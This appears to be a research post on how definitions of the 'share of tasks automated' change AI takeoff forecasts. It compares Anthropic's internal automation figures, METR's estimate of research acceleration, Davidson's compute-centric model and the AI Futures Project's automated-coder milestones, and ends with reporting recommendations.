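The highest figures are for code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's code as of May 2026. This figure weights work by amount of code, gives credit for each piece that AI writes, and measures actual use. Converting it to a share of research requires knowing what share of researchers' pay was for writing code. If that share was a quarter, AI has taken over more than 20 percent of research, weighted by pay.

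Even 20 percent may be too high. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code has become the bottleneck. If reviewing takes up a fifth of the time saved, the share falls to 16 percent. The total amount of code also grows when code becomes easier to produce. If programmers write as much as before and AI adds four times that amount, AI writes 80 percent of the code without having taken over any of the earlier work.

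The choice of denominator can matter as much as the choice of weight. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's coding tool makes 2.6 million commits (saved changes to code) a week on the hosting site GitHub. That is 4.5 percent of public commits but less than 1 percent of the 275 million commits GitHub processes each week, presumably because the larger total includes private projects.

Anthropic has also published an index of the AI research that Claude "leads". According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company examined Slack messages and other internal records and rated its work on a scale developed by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. "Leads" refers to AL4, where AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

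In August 2026, 26 percent of the work was at AL4, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The automation share is therefore over 90, 26 or 0 percent, depending on whether the cut-off is AL3, AL4 or AL5.

Fractional credit gives a figure in between. If work at AL4 earns half to full credit and work at AL3 earns a quarter to half, the share is 29 to 58 percent. These credits are guesses, because the scale doesn't specify how much working time AI replaces at each level. The ratings are also uncertain. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* mentions that companies have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

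For jobs in general, Anthropic's Economic Index comes closer to fractional credit. It estimates the share of each occupation that Claude can perform by weighting the tasks Claude covers by success rate and importance to the job. This measures capability as well as use, but importance is a poor substitute for time or pay.

Revenue produces much lower shares. Davidson compared revenue directly with the value of automated work, but customers usually pay less for AI than for the labour it replaces, so revenue has to be divided by the relative price:

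deployed share = AI revenue ÷ (labour income × price of AI relative to a person)

If AI revenue is $100 billion, labour income is $50 trillion and AI costs the same as a person for the same work, the share is 0.2 percent. If AI costs a tenth as much, the share is 2 percent, which is above Davidson's limit. The formula overstates the share if part of the revenue comes from entertainment or from work that nobody did before.

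Revenue is also rising fast. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. At those rates, it would take nine months to a year for $100 billion to become $500 billion, the value Davidson assigns to 1 percent of cognitive tasks. A limit based on 2023 revenue therefore needs updating before anyone reuses it.

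Adoption surveys are the least suitable source. They count firms or people that use AI at all, so a company that uses it to draft one email counts as much as one that has automated its accounts. If every firm in the ten-task economy used AI only for task 1, adoption would be 100 percent, but the deployed share by pay would be 3 percent.

| Figure | Weight | Credit | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code written by Claude at Anthropic, over 80% | Amount of code | Fractional | Use |
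| Public GitHub commits by Anthropic's tool, 4.5% | Count of commits | Whole commits | Use |
| AI research that Claude leads, 26% | Work in internal records | Cut-off at "most of a task" | Use, with supervision |
| AI research at AL3 or above, over 90% | Work in internal records | Cut-off at "large portions" | Use, under close direction |
| AI revenue divided by labour income | Money paid for AI | Fractional | Use by paying customers |
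| Adoption surveys | Count of firms or people | Any use at all | Use |

The FTM requires the pay-weighted share of base-year tasks that AI could readily automate, which none of these figures measures. Entering them anyway gives very different forecasts. With a gap of 4 OOMs, 12-fold growth a year and no feedback, full automation of research is 3.4 years away if today's share is 26 percent, 10 months away if it is 80 percent, and 5 months away if it is 90 percent. These forecasts assume that the curve for research has the same shape as the one for the economy.

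How fast a share rises can mislead in the same way. The "leads" index went from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months. On the FTM's curve, that is about three eighths of the way from 1 percent to full automation, so the rest would take another ten months at the same pace. At 12-fold growth a year, that would imply a gap of only about 1 OOM. But the index uses a cut-off, so a modest improvement can move many tasks from AL3 to AL4 at once. Staff may also have started using AI for things it could already do. Both would make the index rise faster than AI's abilities, so the gap is probably wider than 1 OOM.

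### Research input and the pace of progress

Estimates of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving now offer a way to test the shares. Under the same bounds as for output, a share of 26 percent multiplies the company's research input by 1.35 to 2.5, and a share of 80 percent multiplies it by 5 to 125.

Estimates of pace changed during 2026. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In November, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier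 rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's overall estimate as roughly double the earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

A pace of 1.9 does not mean that research input rose by a factor of 1.9. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computation, and extra research directly speeds up only the algorithms. Epoch AI's 12-fold annual growth consists of roughly 3-fold growth from algorithms and 4-fold from physical computation, or 0.48 and 0.60 OOMs. If algorithmic progress rises in proportion to research input, then

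pace = (0.60 + 0.48 × research input) ÷ 1.08

where pace and research input both equal 1 without AI. Doubling research input therefore raises the pace by a factor of only 1.44. The formula also assumes that the benchmark index rises in proportion to OOMs of effective compute.

Running the formula backwards gives the share of tasks automated implied by the observed pace. If AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration, it accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, so AI alone raised the pace to 1.72 times the baseline. That requires 2.6 times the research input. The next table repeats the calculation for both ends of METR's range.

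| Pace compared with before | Pace due to AI alone | Research input | Share if AI does unlimited work | Share if AI only matches people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.5 | 13% | 35% |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 2.6 | 28% | 62% |
| 3.0 | 2.60 | 4.6 | 40% | 78% |

At METR's estimate of 1.9, 26 percent is slightly too low and 80 percent is too high. But the formula leaves out several obstacles, each of which would raise the implied shares. Researchers get in each other's way, so doubling their number less than doubles progress. Davidson ranks this penalty third among the parameters that matter most for takeoff speed. If doubling research input raised algorithmic progress by only 60 percent, the range in the middle row would become 38 to 76 percent. Experiments also need computing power, and a shortage of it can hold back research however much work AI does. And a one-off rise in research input speeds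 up progress most at the beginning, because later improvements are harder to find.

The test is therefore too weak to rule out either published figure. But the 80 percent figure fits only if AI does barely more of each task than people used to do. That is hard to believe of a company that had about 30,000 AI agents working at any one time in August, according to Mint.

The "leads" figure also has a timing problem. METR's 1.9 covers the whole year from October 2025, but Claude led less than 1 percent of the research as late as February. A share of 1 percent raises research input by at most 3 percent, so AI-led work could not have caused much acceleration in those first months. According to Infobae, staff told METR that research advances mainly with AI's help, not through fully autonomous work. An index that counts only AI-led work leaves out most of that help, which is a good reason to prefer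 fractional credit for research.

Surveys of staff suggest a much larger effect. In informal polls, Anthropic employees with access to the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. If research input increased by that much, the share would be between 56 and 92 percent. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and individual gains do not add up to the same gain for the company. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

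Both numbers could still be accurate. Suppose people become 12 times as fast at tasks that take up half of research time and no faster at the rest. The work then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or 0.54, of the original time, so research as a whole is 1.85 times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, which also explains why faster coding moved the bottleneck to code review. If people became infinitely fast at a fraction f of the work, the overall speedup would be 1/(1 − f), which is the same as the FTM's lower bound.

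METR's estimate could be too high or too low. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. But automating more research tasks could speed up progress further. Outsiders cannot easily check the work, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

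The result also depends on which models the analyst includes. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. Including unreleased models rules out that interpretation and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

### Kokotajlo's 2023 run

In 2023, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo ran the FTM with his own inputs. He lowered the requirement for full automation from 1e36 FLOP to 3e29, narrowed the gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 2, and doubled the returns to software research. In his run, AI automated 4 percent of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32 percent in 2026, and runaway progress began in mid-2028.

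Kokotajlo described the narrower gap as optional, but Davidson's filter requires that gap or a similar one. If full automation takes 3e29 FLOP and the gap is 4 orders of magnitude, the FTM's curve implies that AI could already automate about 9 percent of the economy in 2022. The widest gap that passes the filter is 3.4 orders of magnitude.

Whether his forecast for 2026 was right depends on what counts as automating a research task.

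| Definition of the research share | Estimate for 2026 | Kokotajlo's 32 percent |
|---|---|---|
| AI does the work without people (AL5) | 0% | Far too high |
| AI leads the work (AL4) | 26% in August | Close |
| AI leads or collaborates (AL3 or above) | Over 90% | Far too low |
| Fractional credit for AL3 and AL4 | 29–58% | Within the range |
| Share implied by a pace of 1.9 | 28–62% | Within the range |

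The estimate based on pace is probably the fairest comparison, because the FTM's research share matters through its effect on research input. Kokotajlo's forecast passes this test, but so would almost any forecast between 30 and 60 percent. All of these estimates also come from one company, whereas the FTM simulates AI research as a whole.

The forecast's match with the "leads" index is less impressive once the 2024 figure is checked. Claude led under 1 percent of Anthropic's research in February 2026, so by that definition the 2024 figure was presumably also below 1 percent, and Kokotajlo's 4 percent was too high. The later rerun of the FTM includes a guess that AI could automate 1 to 10 percent of research tasks in late 2024. That range contains his figure, but it estimates capability, not use. Comparing the forecast with the rerun's estimate for 2024 and Anthropic's index for 2026 can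 make it look right in both years, but only because the definition changes between them.

Getting both shares right would not confirm Kokotajlo's inputs either. With a gap of 2 OOMs, going from 4 to 32 percent takes about 1.1 OOMs of effective compute. At the rate Epoch AI measured, compute grows by about 2.2 OOMs in two years. If the share rose from 4 to 32 percent in those two years, the gap is closer to 3.9 OOMs, which is almost exactly Davidson's best guess.

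The same difficulty arises with the FTM's default settings, which keep the automated share of all cognitive tasks, including research, close to zero until it reaches 1 percent around 2029. One percent of all cognitive tasks is worth about $500 billion a year, so Anthropic's figures for research, which make the default look much too slow, aren't enough to reject it. That would take evidence from the wider economy that accounts for the price of AI.

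## Running all the combinations and reporting the spread

A modeller can count tasks or weight them by pay, credit whole tasks or fractions of tasks, and measure what AI can do or what firms use it for. These three choices give eight definitions of the automation share. The table below applies all eight to the ten-task example, with compute growing by half an OOM a year and no feedback. The half-task thresholds, adoption lags and growth rule are the same as in earlier sections, and firms take as long to adopt AI for half a task as for a whole one.

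| Criterion | Weight | Credit | 20 percent date | Takeoff time | First year of growth above 20% | Valid input for growth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What AI can do | Count | Whole | year 2 | 8 years | year 4 | No |
| What AI can do | Count | Fractional | year 1 | 9 years | year 3 | No |
| What AI can do | Pay | Whole | year 4 | 6 years | year 6 | No |
| What AI can do | Pay | Fractional | year 3 | 7 years | year 5 | No |
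| What firms use | Count | Whole | year 7 | 4 years | year 7 | No |
| What firms use | Count | Fractional | year 6 | 5 years | year 7 | No |
| What firms use | Pay | Whole | year 8 | 3 years | year 8 | Yes, if a half-automated task frees no labour |
| What firms use | Pay | Fractional | year 7 | 4 years | year 7 | Yes, if it frees half the labour |

Only the last two rows use a valid share in the production equation, which requires the pay-weighted share of work that firms have handed to AI. At most one of the two can be right, depending on whether half-automated tasks save labour. The two rows for counted use also give year 7, but only by coincidence. Their growth rates that year are 29 and 37 percent, compared with 21.5 percent for pay-weighted fractional use.

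The four growth dates based on capability are invalid, and they are also fragile because growth exceeds 20 percent by less than one percentage point in each case. If background growth were 2 percent instead of 3, all four would come a year later, while the four dates based on use would stay the same.

### How the switches interact

Weighting tasks by pay delays the date when the share reaches 20 percent by two years if the share measures capability, but by only one year if it measures use. With whole-task credit, pay weights move the 20 percent mark from task 2 to task 4 under either criterion. AI learns one task a year, but firms adopt one every half-year because the adoption lag shrinks by half a year from each task to the next. If every task had the same lag, the delay would be two years under either criterion.

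Because of this interaction, a modeller cannot test each switch separately and add up the results. If the starting definition counts whole tasks that AI can do, weighting tasks by pay delays the 20 percent date by two years, and measuring use instead of capability delays it by five. Adding these delays puts the date at year 9, but making both changes together puts it at year 8. Adding the separate effects also gives a takeoff of two years, while making both changes together gives three.

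The order of the switches also affects how much of the difference each one seems to explain. Growth passes 20 percent four years later with pay-weighted use than with counted capability. If the modeller changes the weights first, each switch accounts for two of those years, but if the criterion changes first, use accounts for three and pay for one. Publishing all eight results is therefore safer than claiming that pay weighting delays growth by a fixed number of years.

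Under pure relabelling this takes little extra work, since the modeller runs one simulation and interprets the results in eight ways. But feedback can widen the spread. If the pay-weighted share of whole tasks drives progress under the earlier feedback rule, the four capability definitions give takeoffs of 3.0 to 5.8 years. The longest is 1.9 times the shortest, compared with 1.5 times at constant speed.

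The example shows how definitions change the results, but its spread does not estimate the spread in the real economy, because the pay weights, half-task thresholds and lags are all invented. Reversing the order of pay would make the shortest takeoff four years instead of three, and pay weights would no longer delay the 20 percent date under any definition. With the original pay weights and a five-year lag for every task, takeoff would range only from six to nine years.

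### Comparison with parameter uncertainty

Takeoff length in the eight-way table ranges from three to nine years, a factor of three. Davidson's Monte Carlo runs hold the definition fixed, and their 10th to 90th percentile range is 0.8 to 12.5 years, a factor of about 16. The FTM also gives some direct evidence on definitions. The table below adds two more measures of the same runs to the earlier comparison between the economy and AI research.

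| Measure of takeoff | 10th percentile (years) | Median (years) | 90th percentile (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 100 percent of cognitive tasks in the economy | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| 20 to 100 percent of tasks in hardware and software research | 1.6 | 4.3 | 14.6 |
| AI multiplies cognitive output by 2, then by 10 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 8.6 |
| World output grows by 5 percent a year, then by 20 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 12.2 |

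The medians differ by a factor of two, while the percentiles within each row differ by a factor of 9 to 17. In the FTM, then, uncertainty about the parameters matters much more than the choice among these four measures. The real effect of definitions could still be larger, since none of the four counts tasks or allows for slow adoption. (Measured within each run, the growth median of 2.4 years is more reliable than the earlier rough estimate of five.)

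The Monte Carlo range is approximate. Davidson thinks he made the parameters too strongly correlated, which widens the range, but he never drew values outside his "conservative" and "aggressive" limits, which narrows it. His adjusted forecast is 0.3 to 20 years at the same percentiles.

Davidson tested which parameters matter most for takeoff speed by moving each one from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed. His summary ranks the effects but doesn't give their sizes. The last column of the table below shows where a new definition of "share of tasks automated" would matter.

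| Rank | Parameter | Does the definition of the share affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compute needed for full automation | Not if only the weights change; a higher required success rate raises it |
| 2 | Effective FLOP gap | Yes, because the definition determines where 20 percent falls |
| 3 | Penalty for having more researchers work in parallel | No |
| 4 | Returns to software research | No |
| 5 | How much easier AI research is to automate than the economy | Yes, because it compares two weighted curves |
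| 6 | How much unautomated tasks hold back research | Yes, if the new definition divides the work into different tasks |
| 7 | How far extra thinking time can replace training compute | Not directly |

A new definition therefore mainly changes the second most important parameter in Davidson's ranking. In the example, pay weights shrank the gap by 1 OOM, which is small compared with the range of 1 to 8 OOMs that he considers plausible. But his ranking, like testing the switches one at a time, misses interactions between parameters.

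Reducing uncertainty about a parameter such as the gap requires new evidence about AI, but a forecaster can remove the ambiguity in "20 percent" by stating what it means. Pooling the eight definitions into one probability distribution would hide that difference, so it is better to report a separate set of Monte Carlo percentiles for each definition.

### What to report

Anyone who publishes a date or takeoff time based on an automation share should do the following:

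1. State the weight. If it is pay, say whether the wages are means or medians and which country they come from.
2. State the credit rule, the size of the tasks it applies to, and the success rate AI must reach.
3. State the criterion, which may be "readily perform", "readily automate" or actual use. For actual use, give the lag for each group of tasks.
4. Give the base year of the weights and say whether they stay fixed during the simulation.
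5. Name the task domain, such as all cognitive work or AI research alone, and say how it treats the mental part of physical jobs.
6. Say whether the model was relabelled or refitted, and give the date of full automation before and after the change.
7. Publish the threshold curve, with the effective compute and weight for each task or group of tasks.

A short label for the third row of the eight-way table might read: "20 percent in year 4, full automation unchanged at year 10, six-year takeoff; share of all ten cognitive tasks, weighted by base-year pay, counting whole tasks AI can readily perform; relabelled from a count."

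Results need a label stating which definition produced them, because different definitions can give the same headline numbers. When the criterion is use, counting whole tasks and weighting fractional tasks by pay give exactly the same three results. With the thresholds for whole and half tasks, the weights and the lags, a reader could rebuild every row. The FTM has no task list, so its users should instead publish the compute at which the share passes each level, and the old share that corresponds to each new milestone.

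The curve also needs a clearly defined unit of compute. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, points out that effective compute depends on a measure of capability, because "more efficient" means reaching the same capability with less training. Its website now shows the Epoch Capabilities Index by default instead of effective compute. Anyone who gives thresholds on such an index should include the conversion to FLOP.

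### Measuring cognitive output instead of a share

The *Takeoff speeds report* proposes measuring cognitive output as an alternative to reporting a share. Cognitive output is the progress that people and AI together make per unit of time in software research and other mental work, such as mathematics and strategy. It is expressed as the number of remote workers who would make the same progress without AI. Dividing actual output by what people would produce without any AI developed after 2020 gives a multiplier, and takeoff is the time this multiplier takes to rise from 2 to 10.

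The measure covers people and AI together because they complement each other. If output equalled the number of people multiplied by the number of AIs, there would be no sensible way to say how much of it came from AI alone.

Relabelling the automation share doesn't change the multiplier, but entering a different share does, because the FTM uses the share to calculate the multiplier. If cognitive output follows the same bounds as world output, the multiplier reaches 2 when AI has taken over between 21 and 50 percent of the work, and 10 when it has taken over between 54 and 90 percent. In the ten-task example, pay-weighted capability at the lower bound gives a multiplier of 2 in year 7 and 10 in year 10. A user who enters the task count by mistake gets the same multipliers in years 5 and 9.

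### Coding uplift and the automated coder

The AI Futures Project's main milestone in August 2026 compared two ways of running a company. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define an automated coder as an AI so capable that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their preferred way to predict its date uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. In the simple version, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

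wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift at automated coder − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 at the automated coder. That requires 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Each of the other rows below changes one of those inputs.

| Input changed | Wait from August 2026 | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
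| Uplift at automated coder is 32, as in the group's full model | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4, as in an Anthropic staff survey | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.2, the top of METR's measured range | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |

The milestone's definition affects the uplift it requires, but changing the required uplift from 20 to 32 moves the date by less than four months. This low sensitivity is an advantage over the group's earlier method, which extrapolated the length of coding task AI can complete. The AI Futures Project reported that in spring 2026, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the task length an automated coder would need from three years to one. If the task length AI can complete doubles every four months, that revision alone brings the date forward by about six months. Results also depend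 on whose tasks the tests use. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends suggest.

Uplift is hard to measure, however. METR thought its range of 1.04 to 1.2 was too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to join the study. Part of the fast growth that surveys appear to show may come from changes in the sample and the type of average. According to the AI Futures Project, the starting figure of 1.25 is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the later figure of 4 is a geometric mean.

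A reader of the August update raised a deeper objection. Uplift measures how much faster people work with AI, but an automated coder has to work without them. Suppose AI does 95 percent of coding work instantly and cannot do the other 5 percent. Engineers then become 20 times as fast, which meets Kokotajlo's requirement, but a company that fired them could not finish a program that needs any of that 5 percent. The group's full model handles this by assuming that the percentage of coding tasks automated follows a curve that eventually reaches 100. The model therefore still includes an automation share, and its last few percent depend on the assumed shape of the curve.

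A share also returns when a forecaster converts coding uplift into researcher uplift. METR (2026) uses this formula:

researcher uplift = coding uplift^(share of research time spent coding)

If coding becomes 8 times as fast and takes up half of research time, researchers become 2.8 times as productive. They become 1.9 times as productive if coding takes up 30 percent of their time, and 4.3 times if it takes up 70 percent. These figures assume that extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work. If researchers need code and other work in fixed proportions, Amdahl's law gives only 1.8 when coding takes up half their time.

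Estimates also differ on how much faster researchers would have to work to double overall AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates about 5 times as fast, and puts the figure implied by the AI Futures Project's model at around 8. Anthropic's estimate implies about 40. A forecast of "2x uplift" is therefore as ambiguous as "20 percent automated" unless the forecaster specifies whether coding, research labour or overall progress has doubled.

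Forecasters can disagree widely even when they use the same milestone. In August, the median dates for an automated coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. But a fixed definition makes changes in a forecast easier to interpret. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the August update moved it to November 2027. Because the milestone stayed the same, both shifts reflect new beliefs about AI progress.

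In November the group changed its main milestone to a superhuman AI researcher, meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) restated the old forecast for the new milestone, which let readers see how much the forecasters' beliefs had changed. Kokotajlo's August model had given a 50 percent chance of reaching it before 2029, and all the forecasters now expected it in 2027.

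The main reason for the change was METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had sped up, which the group converted into a 1.7-times speedup due to AI. Kokotajlo's August model had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large an effect by November. The finding is open to dispute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report was "missing too much".

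One of the group's November methods also goes back to a share, extrapolating the percentage of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation to predict a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027. That percentage depends heavily on the cut-off level, so the prediction needs the same label as any other forecast based on an automation share.
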